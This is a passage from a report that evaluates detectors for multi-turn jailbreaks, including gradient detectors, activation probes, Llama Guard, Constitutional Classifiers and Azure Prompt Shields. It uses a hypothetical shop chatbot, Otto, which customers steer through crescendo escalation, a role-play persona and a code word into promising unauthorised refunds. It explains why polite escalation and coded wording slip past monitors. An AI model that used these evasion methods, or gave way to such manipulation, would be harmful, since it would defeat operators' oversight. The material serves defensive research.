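The effect on the threshold was much worse. The chosen threshold, which gave the best F1 on the synthetic data, flagged 8.74% of benign conversations there (16 of 183). On WildChat, it flagged 90.85% (1,817 of 2,000). ROC-AUC can stay fairly good when all the benign scores rise, but a fixed threshold then flags more benign conversations.

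The synthetic conversations were easier partly because they were polished and partly because they were short, which gave the detector fewer windows in which to raise a false alarm. The experiment can't separate the effect of realistic content from the effect of length, but an operator would face both. The gradient study's advice is to set thresholds using benign conversations from the service itself and adjust them for length.

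### How extra context dilutes the signal

On Llama, adding more messages consistently weakened the detector against human attacks. The researchers attribute this to dilution. If one message contains most of the evidence, joining it with harmless messages moves the combined gradient away from the unsafe direction.

The two-parameter example illustrates this if we assume, for simplicity, that joining messages averages their gradients. The blunt request (3, 4) scores 1 by itself. Averaged with one harmless message of (4, −3), it becomes (3.5, 0.5), which scores 0.71. With two such messages, the score falls to 0.45. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore catch the request by itself but miss the same request when it is joined to even one of these harmless messages.

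Results from long conversations fit this explanation. Among conversations with at least seven user messages, windows of one and two messages each reached a ROC-AUC of 0.86, while the full history reached 0.74. The same pattern appeared in every tactic with enough examples to analyse. For "hidden intention streamline", the MHJ tactic closest to a crescendo, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.80 with one message to 0.70 with seven.

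Earlier messages don't always dilute the signal. JDPI, the distance-based detector, made fewer errors when it received the user's earlier messages. On Qwen2.5, the gradient detector did best with the full history, though its score of 0.59 was still close to chance. An operator therefore can't copy a window size from one model to another. The threshold from the synthetic Llama test didn't transfer to Qwen either. It flagged between 39% and 83% of WildChat conversations there, depending on the window.

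The researchers tried three ways to repair the detector on Llama:

- They corrected each score for the surrounding context, but the ROC-AUC fell from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72.
- They removed directions typical of benign conversations from the gradients. In a trial with 120 attacks, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.70, which suggests that the benign directions also contained evidence of attacks.
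- They calculated the unsafe direction from multi-turn examples, which gave 0.75 instead of 0.78. That trial had only 20 attacks and 20 benign conversations, so it says little about whether better multi-turn examples would help.

### Scores below chance

The one-message window did no better than chance against the automated crescendos. With a three-message window, the ROC-AUC was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.35), meaning that successful attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations.

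The harmful content in these attacks typically appeared only in the replies, which the detector didn't receive, while the user's messages stayed polite. Real users are less careful, so a WildChat user who is angry or writing a violent story may produce a gradient closer to the unsafe direction than a polite attacker does. The attacks avoided detection even though the attack program had no information about the detector's scores.

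Conversation length may also explain part of the result. The researchers matched the WildChat conversations to the human attacks, which are longer than the crescendos. At least 63% of the WildChat conversations have four or more user messages, while the crescendos average about three. Keeping the highest window score tends to give longer conversations higher scores, because they have more windows. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because the full-history setting gives each conversation only one score and still had a ROC-AUC of 0.32.

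Another 51 crescendos crashed before they finished, leaving only their original harmful requests on record. Adding those requests to the test as if they were attacks raised the one-message ROC-AUC from 0.50 to 0.59. The detector responds to open requests for harmful content, which a crescendo avoids.

If an operator flagged the lowest scores instead of the highest, detection would improve on the crescendos but worsen on the human attacks. With a three-message window, 0.31 would become about 0.69 on the crescendos, and 0.76 would become 0.24 on the human attacks. An operator doesn't know in advance which kind of attack is coming. The reversed detector would also flag the calmest conversations first, including many like the synthetic chats about cooking and travel, which had low scores. An attacker could avoid an alarm by adding a rude sentence.

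### Why Llama Guard 3 scored so low

Llama Guard 3 did even worse than the gradient detector in this test. On the human attacks, its ROC-AUC was 0.45 with three user messages and 0.44 with all of them. On the crescendos, as reported earlier, its ROC-AUC stayed below 0.2.

Llama Guard compares text with a list of harmful categories. Without the chatbot's replies, it had to infer the attacker's plan from questions that fit none of them. In the table customer's case, it would receive the request for a two-line note but not the note itself, which promised a refund.

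This explains why Llama Guard would miss the attacks, but not why it ranked them below real conversations. That is probably because some WildChat users write openly about violence, sex or crime, which its categories cover. The researchers didn't repeat the test with the replies included, so we don't know how much Llama Guard would improve. The 0.19 figure therefore doesn't estimate its performance for an operator who uses it to check replies.

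### Probes in running services

Google and Anthropic have developed activation probes for their own chatbots. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. That work informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The paper's probes monitor only the input.

The simplest version averages a score over all tokens, so it has the same dilution problem as a long gradient window. If 990 tokens in a 1,000-token conversation score −1 and the other 10, which are consecutive, score 5, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless. For further experiments, the researchers selected a version that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which here is 5.

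The next table compares these probes with two other detectors. The multi-turn attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about computer security and become openly malicious. The hard negatives begin similarly but stay harmless.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average over all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
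| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Probe with the highest moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The selected probe missed multi-turn attacks about three times as often as short ones. It still did far better than the probe that took a simple average of the scores, which means that much of that probe's failure came from how it combined them. The moving-average probe caught nearly all the attacks, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about the same subject.

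Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers also set the thresholds without any multi-turn data and gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many multi-turn attacks as the selected probe. It also raised more false alarms on hard negatives, but the percentages imply that it flagged 12 of 61 and the probe flagged 7, a difference that could be due to chance.

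These attacks were probably easier to detect than the automated crescendos in the gradient study, because they were synthetic and each ended with an openly malicious request. The automated crescendos rarely stated their final goal. The paper concludes that the problem of moving from single prompts to conversations is only partly solved.

Google DeepMind also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of inputs gave a lower overall error than either detector alone. A cheaper setting of the cascade still had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The paper doesn't report the cascade's recall on multi-turn attacks. If the probe confidently scores a crescendo as benign, the language model never receives the conversation and the cascade misses the attack.

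Anthropic's probe, like the exchange classifier described earlier, monitors the reply in the context of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on exchanges with a single label for the whole text, although a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. To avoid teaching the probe that the harmless beginning was harmful, they gave each position t in the text a weight based on the probe's own score z:

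weight at t = e^(z at t) / sum of e^z over all positions

If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%. Training then concentrates on the position that the probe already scores highest. This weighting also penalises confident false alarms heavily, because a high score in a harmless text gets a large weight too.

The final system uses the probe to send suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, then combines the two scores. Anthropic ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a trial that didn't affect users' conversations. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. That figure includes any real attacks, so the false-positive rate could be lower. In a separate test, about 198,000 attempts by human attackers produced one serious breach.

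The system detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would not flag Otto's refund promise. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the attempts were crescendos or how the probe scored them. Those results would be useful because, in the Microsoft experiment, the activations of the forbidden reply itself moved towards those of benign examples. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer and was trained on far more varied data, so it may avoid the problem. Testing this would require scoring the same forbidden replies with and without the conversation that led to them.

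## False alarms on real users' conversations

Attacks may make up almost half of a test collection, but they are probably rare in real users' conversations. A detector that scores well on the collection can therefore raise mostly false alarms once deployed.

Suppose a service runs Zscaler's detector on one million conversations, of which 0.1% are attacks. At the 92.1% recall and 2.8% false-positive rate that Hu and colleagues measured, the detector catches 921 of the 1,000 attacks and wrongly flags 27,972 of the 999,000 benign conversations. Only about 3% of the 28,893 flagged conversations are attacks. This percentage, the detector's precision, was 95.9% on the test collection, where 41.7% of the conversations were attacks.

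For half the alarms to be right, the detector could raise only as many false alarms as it catches attacks:

false-positive rate needed = recall × share of attacks / share of benign conversations

That gives 0.921 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.09%, roughly one thirtieth of the measured rate. Raising the threshold to reach 0.09% would also lower recall, so the rate would have to be lower still.

The 0.1% rate is an assumption. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against impersonation and fraud, recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible rates. The next table shows these calculations for the same detector and one million conversations.

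| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,210 | 27,720 | 24.9% | 0.93% |
| 0.1% | 921 | 27,972 | 3.2% | 0.092% |
| 0.01% | 92 | 27,997 | 0.3% | 0.0092% |

An operator can also improve precision by checking only conversations that involve a valuable decision. If 100,000 of the million conversations mention a refund and these include all 1,000 attacks, running the same detector on them alone cuts the false alarms to 2,772 and raises precision to 25%.

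### How common attacks are

Public data give only a rough idea of the true rate. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, counted uses of the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts. One of them, labelled "4chan user", appeared 408 times, or in about 0.04% of the conversations if each use was in a separate conversation. Only 56 people used it, so a few persistent users can greatly affect the rate. The count covers well-known prompts, many of them copied from the internet, and would miss a crescendo attack like the table customer's.

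*ToxicChat* (2023) is closer to a proper survey. Four researchers hand-labelled a random sample of messages to a public chatbot and marked the jailbreaks. But they considered only the first exchange of each conversation, so they couldn't count attacks that developed later.

Automatic labels cover more conversations but can be misleading. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) counts a conversation as a failed jailbreak if only the user's text is toxic, and as a successful one if the chatbot's is too. This rule would count a customer who swears at Otto about a late sofa as attempting a jailbreak, but not the polite customer with the scratched table.

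The furniture shop would have to estimate its own attack rate by having staff read a random sample of conversations. If 0.1% of its conversations are attacks, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Staff would need to read about 10,000 conversations to find ten attacks.

### Carrying risk from turn to turn

Mishra and colleagues use the term Conversational Risk Accumulation for harm that builds up over turns that each look acceptable. Their July 2026 study tracks it with three signals, which a detector updates after every exchange:

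- Drift is the distance between the embedding of the user's original purpose and the embedding of a summary of the current conversation.
- Accumulation measures how much the chatbot has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. Sensitive facts count for more, and the score rises faster as a profile nears completion.
- The compliance trend rises when refusals become less frequent over recent replies, by default the last six turns.

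The simplest detector scales each signal to between 0 and 1 and adds them:

score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance trend

A conversation with a drift of 0.2, an accumulation of 0.1 and no change in refusals (scaled to 0.5) scores 0.07 + 0.045 + 0.10 = 0.215.

CRA-Net replaces the fixed weights with a small neural network. After each turn, the network combines the new signals with a stored summary of the earlier ones, so it can learn, for example, that drift matters more when disclosures are also increasing. Mishra and colleagues trained a variant, CRA-Net DA, to keep the attack type out of that summary, which was supposed to stop it from memorising each type's typical features.

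Both networks were trained on synthetic conversations with eight user messages each. Every type of attack had benign counterparts of the same length on similar topics. A second version of the data used more varied wording to test whether a detector had merely learned the original phrases.

### The test on ShareGPT

Mishra and colleagues measured false alarms on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They first removed conversations with unsafe keywords, which probably made the test easier.

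| Detector | Data used to set the threshold | Threshold | Benign conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | CoSafe | 0.018 | 120 | 100% |
| Weighted sum | Original synthetic data | 0.994 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Weighted sum | Reworded synthetic data | 0.643 | 1,000 | 0% |
| CRA-Net | Original synthetic data | 0.994 | 1,000 | 11.6% or 0% |
| CRA-Net | Reworded synthetic data | 0.643 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
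| CRA-Net DA | Original synthetic data | 0.667 | 1,000 | 0% or 60.0% |
| CRA-Net DA | Reworded synthetic data | 0.697 | 1,000 | 0% |

Two rows have two figures because the paper's text and its results table report different results. The text gives 11.6% for CRA-Net and 0% for CRA-Net DA, while the table gives 0% and 60%, respectively.

The threshold that flagged everything, 0.018, came from CoSafe. CoSafe's comparison conversations are only one message long, so they can't drift and scored close to zero. Almost any longer conversation will exceed that threshold.

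The weighted sum flagged no benign conversations at its new thresholds, but it may also have caught almost no attacks. To reach 0.994, a conversation would need nearly the maximum score on all three signals, and the highest score for any attack in CoSafe was 0.688. The paper doesn't give the detector's recall at these thresholds. On the original synthetic data, a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks also flagged two thirds of the benign conversations.

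CRA-Net DA's result is more promising but fragile. A version trained on five types of attack, including persona hijacking, flagged all 1,000 benign ShareGPT conversations at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. Each conversation's highest score therefore lay within a range of about 0.016. If conversations with a shop's customers scored slightly higher, the false alarm rate could rise from zero to 100%.

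Mishra and colleagues report that CRA-Net DA caught every synthetic attack at the higher threshold and 90% at the lower one. Raising the threshold can't increase recall on the same attacks, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from different data. They also chose the higher threshold using the same ShareGPT conversations on which they reported no false alarms. With ordinary CRA-Net, keeping false alarms at or below 1% reduced recall to 64%.

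Attacks written by people were harder to catch. CRA-Net generally scored 750 of them higher than 222 benign conversations of equal length, with a ROC-AUC of 0.919. But at the threshold from the synthetic data, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the benign conversations. At those rates, if 0.1% of a million conversations were attacks, CRA-Net would catch 207 of the 1,000 attacks and raise about 18,000 false alarms.

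If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 benign conversations, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.09%, an operator would need to test the detector on about 3,300 benign conversations that were not used to set the threshold, and get no false alarms.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

Fiction and security work often cause false alarms because attackers also use stories, as the students did in *Guarding the Guardrails*, or claim to be testing their own systems.

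Persistent follow-up questions can affect the compliance trend. For example, Otto might twice decline to discuss an order because the customer hasn't given the order number, then help once she finds it. Refusals would then become less frequent, as they do in a successful attack. The study's standard version detects refusals by keyword, and its verdicts agreed with Llama Guard 3's on only 11.5% of 200 excerpts.

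People also change the subject for ordinary reasons. When Mishra and colleagues compared three-message attacks with benign conversations of the same length, the weighted sum had a ROC-AUC of 0.083. It nearly always gave the benign conversation the higher score, because drift increases with any change of topic. A shopper who moves from sofas to lamps to delivery times may drift further than an attacker who stays on one subject. The detector also made errors on conversations about Marie Curie and Alan Turing, because it counted the many names in them as disclosures.

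### Why tidy test data hides the problem

Curated benign data contain few of these cases, so tests on such data understate how many false alarms a low threshold causes. The gradient detector's threshold failed for this reason when researchers moved it from synthetic chats to real WildChat conversations.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with single prompts. It tested five detectors on four chatbots. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals, and the fifth filters unusual text. Each threshold was set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied to real users' prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On ToxicChat, it flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of benign prompts, depending on the chatbot. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations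 of detector and chatbot flagged more than 5% of prompts.

Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little, so obvious attacks among them didn't explain the increase. The small number of Dolly prompts didn't explain it either, because MTK raised fewer false alarms with thresholds set on equally small samples from ToxicChat than with the Dolly threshold. Thresholds also transferred better between the two collections of real prompts than from Dolly to either one.

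Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but lowered recall. MTK's average recall over twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% recall on any chatbot. That target is about ten times the rate needed for half the alarms to be right in the example of a million conversations.

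Small changes in the threshold could greatly affect recall. For one kind of attack on Llama 2, MTK's recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate increased from 5.4% to 7.6%.

On Llama 3, adding examples of a missed attack to the reference prompts raised recall for that attack from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, recall for the added attack also fell, and the average for the others dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who updates a detector after a missed attack should therefore retest it on everything else.

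### Matching the response to the cost of an error

Whether 3% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a wrong intervention costs C and a correct one saves S, intervening is worthwhile when precision is above

C / (C + S)

The table applies this to the furniture shop with invented amounts. The savings differ because some responses stop fewer attacks than others.

| Response to an alarm | Cost for a benign conversation | Average saving for an attack | Precision needed |
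|---|---|---|---|
| Block the conversation | £30 | £300 | 9.1% |
| Ask a clarifying question | £0.50 | £100 | 0.5% |
| Pass it to a slower check | £0.05 | £250 | 0.02% |
| Log it for staff to review | £3 | £200 | 1.5% |

At 3% precision, every response to an alarm except blocking is worthwhile. But reviewing all 28,893 alarms at two minutes each would take staff more than 960 hours, so the shop might review only the highest-scoring ones.

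A clarifying question works best if Otto can check the answer. Attackers can lie about their intentions, as the Cisco Talos logs showed, but Otto could ask for the reference number of a refund that staff have approved. In the role-play with Margit, Otto could point out that any refund in the game is pretend. This would take almost nothing away from the customer rehearsing her complaint, but it would leave the attacker without a believable promise.

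Mishra and colleagues recommend that the service respond in steps. It first warns the user and asks what they want, then requires extra confirmation or a login, then switches to a more cautious model or stricter instructions. It ends the conversation only if the risk persists, and it records which signals rose. The researchers don't test how honest users or attackers react to these steps.

### Measured two-stage systems

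A slower second check can make a sensitive first detector usable. Suppose it clears 97% of the 27,972 false alarms and confirms 95% of the 921 attacks. That leaves about 839 false alarms and 875 attacks, so precision rises from 3% to 51%. The check has to work well on conversations the first detector wrongly flagged, which are harder to classify than ordinary ones.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic measured such systems on real traffic.

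| System | Refused on real traffic | Computing cost compared with separate classifiers | Serious breaches per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 0.89 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% | 0.88 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.51 |

The probe in the final system sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received. Combining the classifier's score with the probe's helps because their errors are more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

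Adding a second stage didn't cause most of the drop in refusals that the paper emphasises. That drop is measured from the 0.38% reported in an earlier Anthropic study, but the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The clearer benefit of the two-stage systems is that they use much less compute than the exchange classifier and refuse about as little.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is below the 0.09% from the opening example, but it applies to single queries. If errors were independent, a conversation with five queries would have a 0.25% chance of at least one refusal. Also, few ordinary users discuss the system's subject, weapons of mass destruction, in dangerous detail, whereas a furniture shop trying to detect improper refunds would have to find them among thousands of honest refund requests.

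## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Most detectors in the earlier tests ran on stored conversations or against attack programs. Companies that operate chatbots can also measure a detector on live traffic. Microsoft has described how it responded to crescendo attacks on its products, and Anthropic has published the compute overhead and refusal rates of two generations of its classifiers.

### Microsoft's response to crescendo attacks

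When Microsoft's researchers discovered the crescendo attack, the company relied mainly on two protections against jailbreaks: the system prompt and a filter that rejected messages with malicious intent. Microsoft explained in April 2024 that the filter couldn't find that intent in any single message of a crescendo.

Microsoft then gave the filter the earlier conversation along with the latest message. It reports that this made the attack significantly less effective, even with otherwise unchanged detectors. It also added an "AI Watchdog", a separate system trained on examples of attacks, to check the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Microsoft argues that malicious instructions don't influence the watchdog because it is separate from the chatbot. Separation probably helps because the watchdog doesn't have to do what the user asks, but the watchdog still processes the attacker's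 text and can misjudge it.

The post gives no figures for either defence, including false-positive rates. A significant reduction could mean that successful attacks fell from 80% to 60% or from 80% to 5%. Microsoft does report in the same post that another defence, against instructions hidden in documents, cut successful attacks from more than 20% to a level too low to detect, so it either didn't measure its crescendo defences in the same way or didn't publish the results. Microsoft also updated the model technology behind products such as its Copilot assistants, so even a measured drop in successful attacks on Copilot wouldn't show how much the detectors contributed.

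Two differences may explain why the claim about unimproved detectors seems to conflict with the test in which Llama Guard 3 caught no crescendos. Microsoft's detectors looked for malicious intent rather than harmful subjects, and they may also have received the chatbot's replies, which the Llama Guard test left out.

### What Azure's filter checks

The furniture shop could rent its model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and switch on a detector called Prompt Shields. Microsoft's current documentation lists four classes of user attack that Prompt Shields recognises (attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversation turns inside a message, role-play, and encoded text), but it doesn't list gradual escalation.

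The role-play class covers telling the chatbot to act as another persona without its existing limits, and the invention of Margit fits this well. The class also covers giving the chatbot human qualities such as emotions, thoughts and opinions. A customer who asks Otto which sofa it likes best comes close to that description, and the documentation doesn't give a false-alarm rate for such questions.

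How much of the conversation Prompt Shields receives matters more for a crescendo. According to Microsoft's guide to the older version of its developer portal, Prompt Shields and the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm check the latest user message by default. The guide doesn't apply to the new portal, and the current documentation describes a scan of "user input" without mentioning earlier turns. Microsoft's overview of its safeguards defines user input as the prompt sent to the model, which could mean the whole history or only the newest message.

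Under the older default, Prompt Shields would receive the message that turns Otto into Margit and could flag it. In the crescendo, it would receive the request for a two-line note without Otto's earlier opinion about the scratch. Microsoft found in 2024 that checking a message without the earlier conversation was inadequate. Microsoft may run other checks that the documentation doesn't describe, but the shop shouldn't assume so.

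To test whether Prompt Shields processes the conversation history, the shop could switch off blocking and send a message that Prompt Shields reliably flags, followed by a harmless one in the same conversation. If Prompt Shields also flags the second message, it is probably processing the history. If it doesn't, the shop could join the turns into one text and submit that. This might cause new false alarms, because a transcript inside a single message resembles the fake conversation turns that Prompt Shields is supposed to catch.

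Prompt Shields returns only a yes or no for each request, so the shop can't set its own threshold, but it can choose whether a "yes" blocks the message or only flags it in the logs. If the shop started with flagging only, staff could count the false alarms among their own customers before the filter blocked any messages. According to Microsoft's overview, the flag-only option is available for plain models but not for agents. If Otto were an agent that could issue refunds itself, the filter would have to block messages from the first day.

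In *Prompt Shields*, a separate guide to the service, Microsoft gives a customer-service example in which an alarm either blocks the reply or sends the customer to a human agent. It also warns that the service can miss attacks and flag legitimate messages, and tells operators to add other checks.

Some of those checks are also Microsoft products. Microsoft lists abuse detection and alerts from Defender for Cloud, its security-monitoring product, as further protections for the models it hosts. It says Defender reviews both prompts and replies for suspicious behaviour. But Defender draws on Prompt Shields to detect jailbreaks, so a crescendo that gets past Prompt Shields may not trigger a jailbreak alert in Defender either.

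### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published far more detail, but about a narrower danger. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The "constitution" lists in ordinary language what the chatbot may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, permitted topics include high-school chemistry, and forbidden topics include how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and replies for each entry. The researchers then produced more examples by translating these, rewording them and turning them into known kinds of jailbreak. They also had a language model invent new attacks, some spread over several turns.

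The researchers trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier checked the user's messages. The output classifier checked the reply as the chatbot wrote it, and estimated after every token how likely the finished text was to be harmful. If the estimate rose above a threshold, the service stopped the reply. The output classifier didn't receive the user's message, so they trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the chatbot.

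Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten test questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

One reported attack appeared to succeed, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier raised an alarm. Otto's two-line promise is shorter than that, so with the same fault, the customer would still have received it even if a detector had correctly recognised it.

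The early version also refused many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more lenient one, which focused on chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks instead of a new round of human ones. It refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. On real traffic it raised the share of queries refused by 0.38 percentage points, and it needed 23.7% more computing power. The paper's summary lists these figures beside the thousands of hours of human testing, but that testing was done on the early version, which refused many more harmless requests.

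Anthropic's later summary of this work mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty. The paper reports none, so the summary presumably refers to a later test.

### Judging the reply together with the request

Separate input and output classifiers have trouble when the meaning of a reply depends on the request. Suppose a customer gets Otto to use the word "cushion" for a refund, and Otto then writes that she will receive her cushion on Friday. An output classifier that processes only this sentence would classify it as a delivery date. An input classifier might detect the customer setting up the code, but it would have to do so before Otto had promised anything. Anthropic's testers got chatbots to disguise the names of chemicals in a similar way.

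The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues introduced in 2026 first assesses the user's message by itself. It then scores the reply in small batches as the chatbot writes it, each time with the preceding conversation. In the cushion example, the text it scores would include both the agreement and the promise. In the table customer's crescendo, it would include Otto's original "may sometimes", the request to drop the cautious wording, and the final "will". The researchers didn't need a special training method, because the existing input classifier already worked well when given replies too.

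Earlier figures showed that this roughly halved the rate of serious breaches, but there were so few breaches that the difference could be due to chance. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to beat. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got all eight test questions answered in at least half the usual detail, after an average of 27 hours by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. Another weakness of the comparison is that the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, while the separate classifiers protected the older Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference because such a system's resistance to attack depends mostly on its classifiers.

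The final system, which used its probe as the first stage, had the best result, with one serious breach in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. That attack took 30 hours to find and failed on at least one of the eight questions. At the separate classifiers' rate, the attackers' roughly 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious breaches on average, but one or none would still occur about 12% of the time.

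An "attempt" here also means a single query. Attackers sent one every 32 seconds on average, so many can't have been carefully planned. A successful crescendo with five user messages would presumably count as five attempts and one breach, so the rate per query understates how often a complete attack succeeds. The published results also don't separate crescendos or persona hijackings from other methods.

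Detectors generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Outside experts using automated tools eventually found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that preceded the final one.

### How the newer system became cheap

The exchange classifier used more compute than the separate classifiers because a larger model had to check every reply. Most of the later reductions in compute come from running the larger model on less text.

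In the two-stage system, a small classifier checked everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one that cost three times as much to run. If the larger one costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units

In the earlier version, the first stage was a small classifier that accounted for 77% of the compute. The final system replaces it with a probe, which takes almost no compute. Only the 5.5% of traffic that reaches the second stage adds much, so average compute falls to 0.055 units, about one eighth of the earlier figure.

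For those exchanges, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the alarm threshold is 1 and the probe gives an exchange a score of 3. If the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, and the reply goes through. If the classifier gives it 1, the final score is 1.65 + 0.45 = 2.10, and the system refuses. A moderately high probe score therefore triggers a refusal only if the classifier's score is high enough.

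Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a chatbot on Claude Opus 4. This fits the earlier comparison, in which the final system used 3.5% as much compute as separate classifiers. The first generation added 23.7% to the chatbot's compute, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%.

The system's 0.05% refusal rate on real traffic is an average, and the rate could be much higher for some users. The researchers found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did. If one query in a thousand were about chemistry and the system refused only chemistry queries, it would refuse half of them at the same overall rate. The final system's second stage should make this less likely, but the published figures don't include a separate rate for scientists.

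Anthropic also argues in its summary that attackers can manipulate a chatbot's answer much more easily than its internal activations. That may be true of many jailbreaks, but the Microsoft experiment on Llama 3 is a reason not to assume this of crescendo attacks.

The constitution is in ordinary language, so the furniture shop could in principle write its own to catch unauthorised refunds. It would permit explaining the returns policy and forbid promising a refund after 30 days without staff approval. Sharma and colleagues designed the method for developers to adapt to new dangers, but their tests concern weapons. Like a keyword filter on Otto's replies, the classifier would need the purchase date to tell a proper refund from an improper one.

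### Developers' tests of their models

Developers also test how their chatbots behave without a separate detector. They often publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities and risks. These results matter for detection because a chatbot that reliably refuses harmful requests leaves less for a detector to catch.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's performance on safeguards as comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6's. Anthropic had updated some of its multi-turn tests to reflect new attacker behaviour. This makes the tests more relevant, but it also means that readers can't directly compare the card's scores with those in older cards.

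In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests. One difference was that Opus 5 sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than Anthropic wanted in conversations about harm reduction, which aims to make risky activities less dangerous. In new multi-turn tests on elections, it gave fewer failed or borderline answers than its predecessor.

In both single-turn and multi-turn tests, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, than through the programming interface that other companies use. The version on claude.ai had safety instructions in its system prompt, while the other had no system prompt. A shop that rents the model writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume that its chatbot, Otto, will behave as the same model does on claude.ai. The shop would have to add safety instructions and then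 test the complete chatbot.

In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded between about 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. They tested the models alone, without an operator's system prompt or filters. They measured whether the models gave way, so the results don't show how often a detector would flag the attacks, successful or not.

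An operator needs both figures. If attacks succeed against a model 88% of the time and a detector blocks 91% of them, the share that gets through is

88% × (1 − 0.91) = 7.9%

This is about the same as for the most resistant model with no detector. The calculation assumes that the detector misses successful attacks no more often than failed ones. But polite crescendos may be both more likely to persuade the model and harder to detect, in which case more than 7.9% would get through. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says more generally that added safeguards reduce the risk without eliminating it.

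### Selective publication and missed attacks

Companies decide which of their results to publish. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method to protect the system, which is reasonable because an exact account of what a detector misses would help attackers. But a company could give the same reason for withholding a poor result, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

Companies can't count the attacks that succeed unnoticed, even if they want to publish everything. In Anthropic's trial on real traffic, the system recorded what it would have refused, which was enough to calculate a refusal rate. Calculating recall also requires the number of missed attacks, which look like any other conversation in the records. Tests with invited attackers solve this problem because the researchers know who is attacking, but those attackers are competing for a reward on questions someone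 else chose.

Some real attacks become known in other ways. A bulk-mail operator, for example, falsely described his targets as former users. Cisco Talos could catch him only because hackers had accidentally exposed their own files, which included material that contradicted his claim.

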